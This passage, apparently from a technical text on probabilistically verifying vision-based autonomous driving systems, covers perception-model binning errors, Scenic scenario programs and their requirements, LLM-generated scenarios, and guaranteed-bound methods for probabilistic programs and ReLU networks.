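A finite model has to divide continuous distances into bins, which distorts the car's motion. Suppose the car closes 2 metres per step and the bins are 5 metres wide. A Markov chain would move it to the next bin with probability 0.4 at each step, so it would have about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of passing through five bins in five steps. The real car needs more than ten steps. The standard repair is to replace the 0.4 with a nondeterministic choice between staying in the bin and moving to the next. The model then includes the true motion, so the bound is valid, but the model also permits a car that crosses a whole bin at every step.

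The distortion of the network's detection rate is harder to repair, and it is the subject of Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. Their system is again an emergency brake with a 5-metre requirement. In their first experiment, a weighted coin stands in for the network. It detects the obstacle at distance *x* metres with probability

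p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))),

which is 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 95% at 5 metres.

In the bin from 30 to 40 metres, the detection rate averages about 50%, but it is 62% at the near end and only 38% at the far end. If a fast car takes its one picture in this bin at 40 metres, it misses the obstacle with probability 0.62, while the averaged model uses 0.50. These errors multiply from bin to bin, so a model built from averages can overestimate a car's safety. A confidence interval around the average does not prevent this. With 500 detections in 1,000 pictures, a 99% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.54 and includes neither 0.38 nor 0.62.

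Cleaveland and colleagues build an interval MDP whose limits should cover every distance in the bin. They do it in three steps:

1. They divide the distances into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of pictures.
2. For each bin, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate. This is a cautious kind of confidence interval that never falls short of its stated confidence. For 95% confidence in the final result with five bins, each interval needs 99%.
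3. They fit a logistic curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across each bin, and widen the bin's interval by that amount in both directions.

In the example, the curve changes by 0.245 across the bin, so the interval grows from 0.46–0.54 to about 0.21–0.79, which contains the true range of 0.38–0.62. Narrower bins need less widening in the third step, but they give the model more states, and each bin has a wider confidence interval because it contains fewer pictures.

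They then prove that, with the chosen confidence, the system's true probability of staying safe lies between the smallest and largest values the model checker returns. This statistical bound depends on the motion model being valid and on the fitted curve changing across each bin by at least as much as the true detection rate varies within it.

The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a YOLO11 network as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. For the perception data, Cleaveland and colleagues drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 data points. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. The table shows the bin widths at which each kind of model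 gave a range containing the simulated safety probability.

| Model of the detector | Weighted coin | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in each bin | At most very narrow bins | None |
| Confidence interval in each bin | Very narrow bins only | Narrow bins only |
| Confidence interval of the logistic curve | Almost the same result as with the true rates | Fails for narrow bins |
| Confidence interval plus widening | All | All |

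The averaged model, which follows earlier practice, failed at every width with the real network. The logistic curve did well in the first experiment because the coin's true detection rate was also logistic, which is not the case for any real detector.

A range can contain the true value without being informative, since a range from 0 to 1 always contains it. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their ranges as quite conservative for wide bins, and in the first experiment 70% of the widening would have been enough to contain the true value. A wide range is still more useful than a narrow wrong one, because it leads to the verdict "undecided" where the averaged model would have approved the car.

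The assumptions are more doubtful than the proof. A logistic curve only rises or only falls with distance, so it would miss a narrow band of detector failures around 33 metres, caused for example by a reflection. Clopper–Pearson intervals require independent pictures, but the 360 or so pictures from one drive resemble each other, so the 181,000 data points carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The method also assumes that the detection rate depends only on the current state. Glare that lasts the whole drive would violate this assumption unless the state includes glare.

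*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes the hidden conditions in its problem statement. Each sensor reading depends on the system's state and on a draw from an unknown environment distribution, while the controller and the motion are known and deterministic. The paper covers building an abstraction from recorded runs and verifying the system with it, and adds a third task of validating the resulting guarantee for a deployment.

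### Unknown traffic, and evidence

A finite model has a fixed set of variables, but the number of cars on a road changes. With up to five other cars, each in one of 100 positions, there are about 10 billion combinations. If the cars are interchangeable, only the number in each position matters, which leaves about 97 million.

We can justify the limit of five cars by calculating how often more appear. Suppose the number of cars in view follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The probability of more than five cars is then 0.06%, and adding this to the failure probability for up to five cars gives a valid upper bound. If the requirement allows only one failure in a million, the limit has to rise to nine cars, which raises the number of combinations to more than four trillion. A probabilistic program needs no limit, because it draws the number of cars and then loops over them.

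A finite model can handle evidence, such as a sensor alarm, even though its transition probabilities are fixed and the evidence changes the probability of everything that came before it. If the model has a state for runs that the evidence rules out, the conditional probability is a ratio of two ordinary queries. Jansen and colleagues combined this method with step-by-step exploration on five benchmarks, some with infinitely many states and some with millions.

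A radar reading is continuous, so any exact value, such as 31.72 metres, has probability zero and the ratio becomes 0/0. One has to use probability densities instead, or condition on a range such as "between 31 and 32 metres". Morettin and colleagues express conditioning on such a range as a ratio of two integrals over both yes-or-no and real-valued variables, so the distance does not have to be divided into bins.

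### When a finite model is enough

A finite model is the better choice where it fits, because a model checker returns exact values or guaranteed bounds for it, often within seconds. An engineer needs recordings of whole drives to find out whether the model fits, since shuffled pictures cannot reveal a shared cause.

The most informative check is to compare the error rate immediately after an error with the overall error rate in the same state. In the glare example, these are 47% and 7.8%. In 1,000 drives of three frames each, the engineer would find about 22 with three misreadings, whereas the chain predicts one in 2,000. A gap like this means the state omits a cause of the errors. If someone can identify and label that cause, adding it to the state may be enough. If nobody can, limits that span the best and worst recorded drives are safer than an average, though they cover only conditions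 no worse than the worst on record.

Bins need a different check, which is to halve their width and run the model again. If the computed failure probability changes by more than its distance from the permitted one, the bins are too wide to support a verdict. With conservative intervals, repeated halving should narrow the computed range at first, then widen it once each bin holds few pictures. If the permitted probability still lies inside the narrowest range, the verdict is "undecided", and only more data or a better description of the detector will change it.

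Counting the pictures behind each row of the perception table is also worthwhile whenever the state gains a feature. Once most rows are empty, a formula has to replace the table as the representation of the detector's errors. If causes also influence one another, or the number of objects has no sensible limit, a few lines of code could generate most of the list of states, and it makes sense to write that code instead.

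## Writing the environment as a probabilistic program

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language for physical scenes. A Scenic program describes where cars, people or robots are and how they behave. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced the language for single moments, such as a traffic jam seen from one of the cars in it. A second *Scenic* paper (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended it to behaviour over time, which modelling a closed loop requires. Version 3, described in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023), added three-dimensional shapes. The latest release on PyPI, the Python package index, dates from May 2026.

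A general-purpose probabilistic language could express the same scenes, but writing the geometry would be laborious. For example, placing a car half a metre from the kerb requires the car's width, which depends on its model. In Scenic, `left of spot by 0.5` is enough, because the compiler works out how the properties depend on each other and evaluates them in the right order.

### The braking example in Scenic

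The program below puts the car with automatic emergency braking behind a second car, which brakes without warning. It leaves out the lines that load a road map, and its numbers are invented.

```
 1  model scenic.simulators.carla.model
 2  param weather = Discrete({'ClearNoon': 0.9, 'ClearSunset': 0.1})
 3  gap = Range(10, 50)
 4  leadWidth = TruncatedNormal(1.9, 0.15, 1.5, 2.5)
 5  delay = VerifaiRange(5, 10)
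 6  behavior CruiseThenBrake(delay):
 7      strength = TruncatedNormal(0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 1)
 8      do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=12) for delay seconds
 9      while True:
10          take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(strength)
11  ego = new Car with behavior SystemUnderTest()
12  lead = new Car ahead of ego by gap, with width leadWidth,
13             with behavior CruiseThenBrake(delay)
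14  require lead in ego.lane
15  record (distance from (front of ego) to (back of lead)) as clearance
16  terminate after 20 seconds
```

Line 1 loads the CARLA driving simulator's library, which defines roads, cars and actions. Line 2 sets the sun low in 10% of runs. Line 3 draws the gap between the cars uniformly from 10 to 50 metres, and line 4 draws the lead car's width from a bell curve cut off at 1.5 and 2.5 metres. Line 5 has the lead car brake at an unspecified time.

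Lines 6 to 10 define a behaviour, a function that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions. The lead car follows its lane for a while and then brakes until the run ends. Each `take` passes control to the simulator for one time step.

Line 11 creates the ego car, the one under test. `SystemUnderTest` stands for code that passes each camera picture to the network and brakes if the controller commands it. Line 11 gives no position, so Scenic uses the library's default, a random point on the road. Lines 12 and 13 place the lead car straight ahead, and line 14 requires it to be in the same lane. Line 15 logs the distance at every step so an engineer can check the 5-metre requirement afterwards.

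The position of a random draw in a behaviour affects what the program models. Line 7 draws the braking strength once per run, so about 2% of lead cars brake with a strength above 0.9 throughout. If the draw were inside the loop, Scenic would repeat it at every step. Over a three-second stop with ten steps per second, the average strength would almost always lie between 0.65 and 0.75, and sustained hard braking would disappear from the model.

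### How requirements change the distribution

A `require` line means the same as `observe` in the earlier examples, so Scenic discards every scene that fails it. The features of the remaining scenes may therefore no longer follow the distributions in the program.

Line 14 has this effect because `ahead of` places the lead car straight ahead even where the road curves. Suppose half of all starting points are on bends, where a car straight ahead is still in the lane only if the gap is at most 20 metres. Scenic then keeps every draw on a straight road and a quarter of those on bends, which is 62.5% of all draws.

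| | As written | After line 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Start on a bend | 50% | 20% |
| Gap below 20 metres | 25% | 40% |
| Average gap | 30 m | 27 m |

If the car fails in 4% of runs on bends and 1% of runs on straight roads, regardless of the gap between the cars, the intended failure probability is 2.5%, but the program gives 1.6%. The requirement does not mention bends. The specifier `following roadDirection from ego for` fixes the error by placing the lead car along the curve of the road. It measures the distance between the cars' centres.

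Scenic also enforces built-in requirements that are not written in the program. Objects must not overlap and must lie within the permitted area. In Scenic 2, they also had to be visible from the ego car, by default within 50 metres, so a gap drawn uniformly from 10 to 90 metres would lose about half its range. Scenic 3 dropped this default. It also corrected `ahead of`, which had ignored the ego car's length. Before the correction, a specified gap of 20 metres left less than 18 metres between two ordinary cars. Upgrading from Scenic 2 to Scenic 3 can therefore change a scenario's failure probability.

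Fremont and colleagues report that their scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. That is fast enough for testing, but a high number of rejected draws is a useful warning. If a program keeps only one draw in 300, the scenes it produces may look very different from what its written distributions suggest. Scenic reduces the number of attempts by ruling out positions that can't work, such as those too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit, before it draws. This saves time without changing the final distribution.

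A soft requirement, such as `require[0.5]` followed by a condition, applies only with the given probability. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, the condition then holds with at least that probability. Suppose an engineer applies `require[0.5]` to low sun, which line 2 draws with probability 0.1. When Scenic enforces the requirement, the sun is certainly low, and otherwise it is low with probability 0.1. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. In general, the result is

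p + (1 − p) × q,

where *p* is the number in brackets and *q* is the probability of the condition under the hard requirements alone.

This formula holds because Scenic decides whether to enforce the requirement before it draws a scene and keeps that decision however many draws it rejects, as Scenic's *Scene Generation* describes. Translating the program into another language as a coin flip followed by `observe` would produce a new flip after each rejection. Most draws with the requirement enforced would be rejected, so most accepted draws would be ones without it, and low sun would have probability 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.18. Soft requirements suit test sets that need enough examples of a rare condition. For estimating a failure probability, it is safer to draw the feature with the intended probability.

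Requirements about a whole run can hide failures. Suppose an engineer wants only runs that continue to the next junction and writes `require eventually ego in intersection`. Scenic then discards every run in which the car crashes before the junction. If 20 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, 15 of them before the junction, the measured crash rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%. A requirement should therefore restrict only what the environment does, and never anything that the system under test can influence.

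### Choosing the features

A feature belongs in the program if it changes the pictures the network receives, how the vehicles move, or how likely another feature is. Low sun affects the pictures, and a wet road affects both the pictures and the braking distance.

Some important features of an environment are hard to guess. Fremont and colleagues tested a simulated car that turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. They varied the crossing car's speed, the distance at which the traffic light changed, and the junction. They ran 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, and the cars came within 5 metres of each other in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. The car failed most often at junctions with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres. Both cars merged into the same lane at once there, which a program with one fixed junction could have missed.

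If the program omits a feature, the simulator fills in a default value for every picture. For example, if the braking program didn't mention the weather, every run might take place at noon under a clear sky, and a bound of 1% would hold only under those conditions.

### Finding the distributions

For the braking program, the evidence might look like this:

| Feature | Evidence | In the program |
|---|---|---|
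| Gap | Recorded traffic | Distribution fitted to the data |
| Low sun | 100 recorded drives | Draw with an uncertain probability |
| Lead car's width | Vehicle registrations | Draw weighted by vehicle model |
| Braking strength | Expert judgement | Several plausible distributions |
| Moment of braking | None | Unresolved choice |

Recorded data needs the right weighting. By default, Scenic draws positions uniformly over the road surface, but traffic is not spread evenly. If motorways make up 5% of a region's road surface and carry 30% of its traffic, uniform draws will select them only one-sixth as often as they should. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives an example program for dense traffic that uses a specific distribution for the distance between cars and draws the location uniformly over all three-lane roads in a city.

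Ranges raise a similar problem. An example in *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, specifies the ego vehicle's target speed and braking force as ranges. This provides variety for a benchmark, but `Range` makes every value in the interval equally likely. The 21% failure rate at the junctions also comes from uniform draws, so it isn't an estimate of how often the car would fail in traffic.

When only expert judgement is available, an engineer can run the analysis with several distributions that the experts consider plausible. If the verdicts differ, the judgement is too weak to support a single distribution. An engineer can also use regulations to set the limits of a range, but usually not to justify a distribution within it. For example, a regulation on emergency braking specifies situations that the car must handle, but typically not how often they occur.

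The moment of braking has no defensible distribution because it depends on what another driver does. `VerifaiRange` in line 5 makes it an external parameter, whose value comes from outside the program, usually from a search tool such as VerifAI. Scenic doesn't require such a parameter to have a fixed distribution, so it is the closest equivalent of `choose` in the five-line program.

A search over delays can find a bad one, but a bound on the failure probability has to hold for every delay in the range. One can fix the delay at 5 seconds, bound the failure probability, and repeat this for 6, 7 and so on up to 10. The largest of these bounds covers only the delays tried, unless one can also limit how much the failure probability changes between them. The choice of 5 to 10 seconds as the range also needs to be justified.

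### Uncertain parameters

The probability of low sun is estimated from only 100 drives. In the earlier glare example, 10 glare drives in 100 meant that the crash probability could be anywhere between 1.1% and 3.8%. A program can represent this uncertainty by making the frequency of glare an unresolved choice within its confidence interval, with the same value used throughout the analysis. If the requirement allows a crash probability of up to 3%, the verdict is "undecided", because some values in the interval meet the requirement and others violate it.

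The Bayesian alternative also draws the frequency at random, from a distribution based on the recorded drives. If every frequency was equally plausible before the drives, the average crash probability is about 2.3%, which appears to meet the requirement. But there is about a 15% chance that the true crash probability exceeds 3%, and this figure should be reported alongside the average.

Errors in fitted parameters can also be correlated. In a straight line fitted to recorded gaps and speeds, an error in the slope usually comes with an opposite error in the intercept. Separate confidence intervals would allow both parameters to take their worst values together. The resulting bound is safe but pessimistic, and a joint confidence region gives a tighter one.

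### Attaching the renderer and the network

A Scenic program produces a starting scene and a policy, which chooses the other vehicles' next actions based on what has happened so far. The program contains no physics, so at each time step Scenic sends the actions to the simulator, which moves everything and renders a picture. Scenic then reads back the new positions and speeds. To attach a new simulator, a developer writes a library of its objects and roads and an interface that translates between Scenic and the simulator.

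The features in the program must match what the simulator can render. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which Fremont and colleagues used as a renderer, each car model has a fixed shape, so line 4 would change the width in Scenic's calculations but not in the picture. The program can avoid this mismatch by sampling the car model and deriving the width from it, as their library does.

An engineer can include the network in the closed loop in two ways. The first is to connect the real network to the simulator's camera. This preserves the network's actual errors, but the simulator and network become a black box, so one can sample runs but cannot calculate with the program's formulas. The second is to replace the camera and network with a perception abstraction, and the simulator with equations of motion. This gives a complete program that a verifier can analyse, but any bound then depends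 on the abstraction being accurate.

### The original car-detection study

Fremont and colleagues first used Scenic to test and train networks, not to bound failure probabilities. Their main study, from 2019, examined SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in pictures. They trained it on 4,000 pictures from Grand Theft Auto V, 1,000 each for scenes with one, two, three and four cars. Car colours followed real statistics, and the 13 car models were equally likely.

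Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the network finds. On general scenes, precision was 83.1%. It rose to 85.7% at noon in sunshine and fell to 72.8% at midnight in rain, while recall stayed between 92% and 95%. So on rainy nights the network detected more cars that weren't there, but did not miss more real ones. In an emergency braking system, such errors would tend to cause needless braking.

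A second experiment started with 5,000 pictures from an existing data set and replaced 250 of them with pictures of one car partly hiding another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and it stayed at about 73% on pictures like the originals. Individual runs varied by several points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Fremont and colleagues also investigated a picture of one car in which the network detected three. They wrote variants of the scene, each varying some features and fixing the rest, and rendered 150 pictures of each variant. Precision was 33.3% on the original picture. Varying the background raised it to only 50.5%, while varying the car's model and colour raised it to 80.3%. Further variants showed that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also mattered. When they replaced a tenth of the general training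 set with pictures of close cars, overall precision rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, and recall fell by about one point.

The same procedure can help choose features for an environment program. If varying a feature changes the network's error rate, that feature needs a well-founded distribution. If varying it makes no difference in several different scenes, a rough distribution may be enough.

### Generating programs from text and recordings

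Writing scenario programs takes time and knowledge of the language, so several groups have tried to automate it. *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-4 a short explanation of Scenic, worked examples and an English description of a new scenario.

In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested 13 language models on 30 scenario descriptions and asked 11 researchers to rate the programs written by five of the models. Depending on the model, 11 to 23 of the 30 programs produced a simulation. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.8 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for the reference programs. The researchers' ratings averaged 67% of the maximum for easy scenarios and 24% for hard ones. Newer models may do better.

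A program that runs may still describe the wrong scene. The smallest of the five models produced 21 simulations, one more than GPT-4o, but often left out important elements or added unwanted ones. Bauerfeind and colleagues also point out that a file containing only comments compiles without error.

*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the error rate by generating a program in parts. It first writes the map and weather settings, then the road layout, the ego car, the other objects, and finally the restrictions. At each stage, the language model receives the code written so far, along with similar examples and documentation. The paper tests the system on 123 scenarios from sources such as crash descriptions and United Nations vehicle regulations, and introduces framework accuracy as a measure of how well the whole system works.

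| Method | Programs that compile | Framework accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble stored pieces of code | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| Generate the whole program at once | 16.3% | 10.9% |
| Generate it part by part | 76.4% | 58.2% |

If the description does not clearly specify the map, weather or vehicle model, the system defaults to Town05, a clear noon and a Lincoln MKZ. These defaults are convenient for a single test, but in an environment model they silently turn three features into constants.

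The input can also be a video. Bauerfeind and colleagues cite an earlier system, ScriptGPT, that successfully generated simulations for 64% of 50 videos. But each video shows only one scene, and estimating a distribution requires a representative sample of drives.

Compilation rates and ratings of individual simulations do not show whether a program's probabilities are right. A sentence such as "the car ahead brakes suddenly" contains no frequency, so the language model has to invent one. Crash reports are particularly misleading because they describe only drives that ended in a crash. In the glare example, more than 99.9% of crashes happen in glare, so a program that took its glare frequency from crash reports would overstate the crash probability tenfold. Language models can save work in writing the geometry and behaviours, but each distribution still needs evidence from ordinary traffic.

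### How mistakes show up

If the program omits a feature, such as the glare missing from the earlier Markov chain, the network's error rate differs between recorded drives with the same gap, weather setting and lead-car width. Simulated drives with the same settings will not show this difference, because the renderer never varies the omitted feature.

In Scenic, separate random draws are independent unless the programmer links them. A program can therefore match the data on each feature but get the combinations wrong. Suppose 20% of recorded cars drive fast and 20% follow closely. Independent draws make 4% do both. If only 0.5% do both in the recordings, the program produces this dangerous combination eight times as often as it should. Independent draws can also make a dangerous combination too rare, as with rain and darkness in winter.

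Outside behaviours, Scenic doesn't allow an `if` that depends on a random value, so the programmer has to express the dependence another way. One way is to draw the speed and the time between the two cars and multiply them to get the gap. Another is to draw a complete row from the recorded data, which preserves all its dependencies but produces only combinations already in the data.

Over-tight requirements cause many rejections and shift or cut off the distributions of the sampled features. An engineer can detect this by sampling a few thousand scenes and comparing each feature's distribution with the one specified on its line of the program, as in the table for line 14. Removing one requirement at a time then shows which one is responsible. The engineer can also check the requirements against recorded situations. If the program rejects a situation that occurred, it gives that situation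 probability zero, and no bound computed from the program will cover it.

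## Computing guaranteed bounds when every run is finite

If every run of a program ends within a fixed number of steps, the program's failure probability is a finite combination of sums and integrals. A verifier can then compute the exact probability or a guaranteed bound on it from the program text, without sampling runs. This requires formulas for everything in the loop, so equations of motion must replace a black-box simulator such as CARLA. For the camera and network, the verifier needs either a perception abstraction or the network's weights together with a formula for its inputs.

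### Exact answers without a large network

Suppose the gap to the car ahead is uniform between 10 and 50 metres, and the network misses that car in a picture with probability gap/100. (The numbers are again invented.) The overall probability of a miss is

P(miss) = ∫₁₀⁵⁰ (1/40) × (g/100) dg = (50² − 10²) / 8000 = 0.3.

PSI, a solver that Gehr, Misailovic and Vechev introduced in 2016, handles such integrals as formulas, much as a computer algebra system does. It doesn't need to divide the distance into bins, so it avoids binning errors. However, many integrals have no closed form, and the formulas can grow rapidly as the program branches.

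SPPL, a probabilistic language from 2021, avoids hard integrals by restricting what a program may contain. It translates the program into a sum-product expression, which builds a distribution from single-variable distributions, using weighted sums for alternatives and products for independent parts. The earlier glare example is a sum of two cases with weights 0.1 and 0.9, where each case is a product of three independent frames. Conditioning on a fact about one variable produces another sum-product expression. But a condition can't compare two continuous random variables, such as a random gap and a random braking distance.

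For programs whose variables take finitely many values, decision diagrams are often the most compact representation. A decision diagram is a graph in which each node represents one random draw and has one arrow for each outcome. Runs with the same future share a node. For example, a car drives for ten frames and crashes if the network misreads three in a row. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of correct and incorrect readings, but all that matters at any frame is whether the current streak of misreadings is zero, one or two. The diagram therefore has at most three nodes per frame, and 24 in total. A solver starts at the last frame and works backwards, giving each node the average of its two successors' values, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

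Dice, a probabilistic language, compiles programs into such diagrams. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses Dice to check Markov chains too large for ordinary model checkers. Its tool, Rubicon, translates a PRISM model into a Dice program that starts in the initial state, takes a fixed number of steps, and returns true if it has passed through a target state. The probability that the program returns true is the answer to the PRISM query.

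The main example has *n* factories, whose workers decide each day whether to strike. Each factory has its own probabilities of starting and ending a strike, and the task is to compute the probability that all of them are on strike at once within a given number of days. A model checker's transition table covers the joint state of all the factories, so it contains about 2ⁿ different probabilities. For ten factories, the compressed form of the table already has 1.9 million nodes, and neither PRISM nor Storm got beyond 15 factories in half an hour. A decision diagram treats each factory's decision as a separate draw, which leaves only 4*n* different probabilities. Rubicon handled models with ten times as many states. It was still far faster when all the factories also depended on the same weather, so they do not have to be fully independent.

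The diagram's structure does not depend on the probabilities, so one can build it once and evaluate it for many different probabilities. For 15 factories over 15 days, building it took 40 seconds, and each evaluation took about a tenth of that. This is useful for uncertain parameters such as the frequency of glare.

Storm outperformed Rubicon on several standard benchmarks, because a diagram stays small only if many runs have the same possible continuations. A diagram also stores only finitely many runs, so Rubicon can't analyse a loop that has no limit on its iterations. Dice doesn't allow unresolved choices, but the noDice tool from the runway example does.

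### Brackets, and what conditioning does to them

When an integral has no closed form, a verifier can still bracket it. GuBPI, a tool whose name stands for guaranteed bounds for posterior inference, runs the program on whole intervals of random values at once. In the example above, a gap between 10 and 20 metres has probability 0.25, and in that interval the network misses the car with probability between 0.1 and 0.2. Adding up the four 10-metre intervals gives

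The lower bound is 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.25, and the upper bound is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.35.

Halving the intervals narrows the bounds to 0.275–0.325. The bounds always contain the true value of 0.3 because the intervals keep the best and worst case, whereas the bins in a Markov chain replaced every distance in a bin with an average.

The same technique works for unresolved choices, such as the unspecified braking delay in the Scenic program. Running the program on the whole interval from 5 to 6 seconds gives a bound that holds for every delay in that interval.

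Conditioning makes brackets wider, because the conditional failure probability is a quotient (runs that fail and pass the observation, over all runs that pass it) and both parts need bounds. Suppose a radar reports that the gap is below 35 metres. With 10-metre intervals, all runs between 10 and 30 metres pass, and those between 30 and 40 are undecided. The bounds are then:

| Runs | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
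|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, and the network misses the car | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.141 |
| Pass, and the network detects the car | 0.375 | 0.600 | 0.484 |
| Pass (either case) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 |

Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the largest numerator by the smallest denominator, gives bounds of 0.10–0.45. These are valid but wider than necessary, because every missed car that passes the observation also counts in the denominator. Comparing misses with detections gives a tighter lower bound of 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.600) = 0.11 and a tighter upper bound of 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.375) = 0.375. The true value is 0.225.

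Rare observations are much harder to handle. Suppose the verifier has found that runs that pass the observation and then count as failures have total probability 0.00001, runs that pass and are safe have 0.00008, and runs still undecided have 0.001. An undecided probability of 0.001 would be small when bounding an unconditional failure probability, but here it leaves the conditional failure probability anywhere from about 1% to 93%. For a useful bound, the undecided probability has to be small compared with the probability of the observation. If the lower bound on the observation's probability is zero, there may be no useful upper bound on the conditional failure probability.

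Some methods also divide the input space into regions but do not produce a bracket. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) follow a probability distribution through the layers of a network. At each layer they sort values into categories, for example negative, zero and positive. The sorting discards the details, so they assume that all values within a category are equally likely. They describe the result as an average case and "not safe". The computed probability can be too high or too low, so it can't support a claim that a failure probability is below a limit.

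### Splitting the inputs of a network

A network is a formula too, although a very long one. Most verification methods assume that its only non-linear operation is the ReLU function, max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A simple example is a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, distributed uniformly on the square from −1 to 1. The network outputs max(0, *x*) + max(0, *y*), and an output above 1 is unsafe. The unsafe region is the triangle where both inputs are positive and their sum exceeds 1. The triangle has area 0.5 and the square has area 4, so the failure probability is 0.125.

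A verifier that has no description of the triangle can find this number by branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. Over the whole square, the output ranges from 0 to 2, which leaves the square undecided. The verifier then cuts the square into quadrants. In three of them, at least one input is negative, so the output is at most 1 and these quadrants are safe. The fourth is undecided and has probability 0.25.

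The verifier then cuts the undecided quadrant into four smaller squares. The square nearest the origin is safe, because neither input exceeds 0.5. The square in the opposite corner is unsafe, because both inputs are at least 0.5 (the only point where they sum to exactly 1 has probability zero). The other two squares remain undecided, and the verifier cuts them in the same way.

| After cutting | Certainly unsafe | Undecided | Failure probability |
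|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Twice | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 to 0.1875 |
| Three times | 0.09375 | 0.0625 | 0.094 to 0.156 |

The verifier can stop as soon as the bracket shows whether the network meets the requirement. Two rounds are enough to prove that the network meets a requirement that allows a failure probability of 0.2, or that it violates one that allows 0.05. If the limit were exactly 0.125, the verifier would keep cutting squares forever, because some would always lie across the edge of the triangle.

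Each round halves the undecided probability, and with two inputs it doubles the number of undecided squares. The count rises much faster with more inputs. With five inputs, cutting every side of a box in half gives 32 smaller boxes, and roughly half of them still touch the boundary, so halving the undecided probability takes about 16 times as many boxes. With nine inputs, it takes about 256 times as many.

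Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, reduce the number of boxes by choosing the cuts more carefully. Their inputs follow a normal distribution, for which the probability of a suitably aligned box is easy to compute. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It takes the undecided box with the highest probability.
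2. It samples points in the box, runs the network on them, and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the safety limit.
3. It fits a regression tree to these points. The tree divides the box into smaller boxes whose sides roughly follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.
4. It applies CROWN, an existing method for bounding a network's output, to each new box and labels the box safe, unsafe or undecided.

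The samples only determine where to cut. A box counts as safe or unsafe only if CROWN proves it, so the bound is guaranteed even if the samples are unrepresentative, leaving aside floating-point rounding errors.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise an aircraft on how to avoid another and are a standard test for verifiers. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. In the situation tested, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. For one network, the algorithm took 47 seconds to bound the probability of a safe output between 0.985 and 1. For another, it took 386 seconds and the bounds were wider, at 0.924 and 1. Across all nine, the gap between the bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076. Plain branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side in half, did not finish on any of the networks within two hours.

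The second test was a controller for landing a simulated rocket, a network with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. The undecided probability ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, although this network is much smaller than the ACAS Xu networks. At 0.65, the bracket hardly constrains the failure probability. To save time, Li and colleagues stopped cutting boxes once their probability fell below 0.001, so at least 650 such boxes must have been left over in the 0.65 case.

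### Splitting the neurons instead

The tiny network has only two ReLU operations, and cutting the square where they switch gives the exact answer. If both inputs are positive, the output is *x* + *y*, and the probability that it exceeds 1 is the area of the triangle where *x* + *y* > 1, divided by 4. In the other three cases, the output can't exceed 1.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, apply this idea to larger networks. Each split divides the runs according to whether the number entering a chosen ReLU is negative. On either side of the split that ReLU is linear. For the ReLUs not yet split, the method uses straight lines that lie above and below the function. In the example, max(0, *x*) lies between 0 and (*x* + 1)/2 for every *x* from −1 to 1, which leads to the following steps:

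1. Before any split, the output is at most 1 + (*x* + *y*)/2. This exceeds 1 on half of the square, so the failure probability is between 0 and 0.5.
2. After a split on *x*, the negative side is safe. On the positive side the output is at most *x* + (*y* + 1)/2, which exceeds 1 on a quarter of the square. The bracket is now 0 to 0.25.
3. After a split on *y*, no approximation remains, and both bounds equal 0.125.

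A network has finitely many neurons, so this process must end. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound, meaning that it never confirms a false claim, and complete, meaning that it eventually confirms every true one. This can take a long time, because *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. In practice, many neurons never change sign over the inputs in question and need no split.

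The order of the splits can greatly affect how many are needed. One version of the method starts at the first layer, where the linear bounds are exact, and works forward, which suits fully connected networks. Convolutional networks can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer, and for these it is better to start with the neurons whose splits are expected to bring the largest improvement. On some of these networks, that choice reduced the number of splits a hundredfold.

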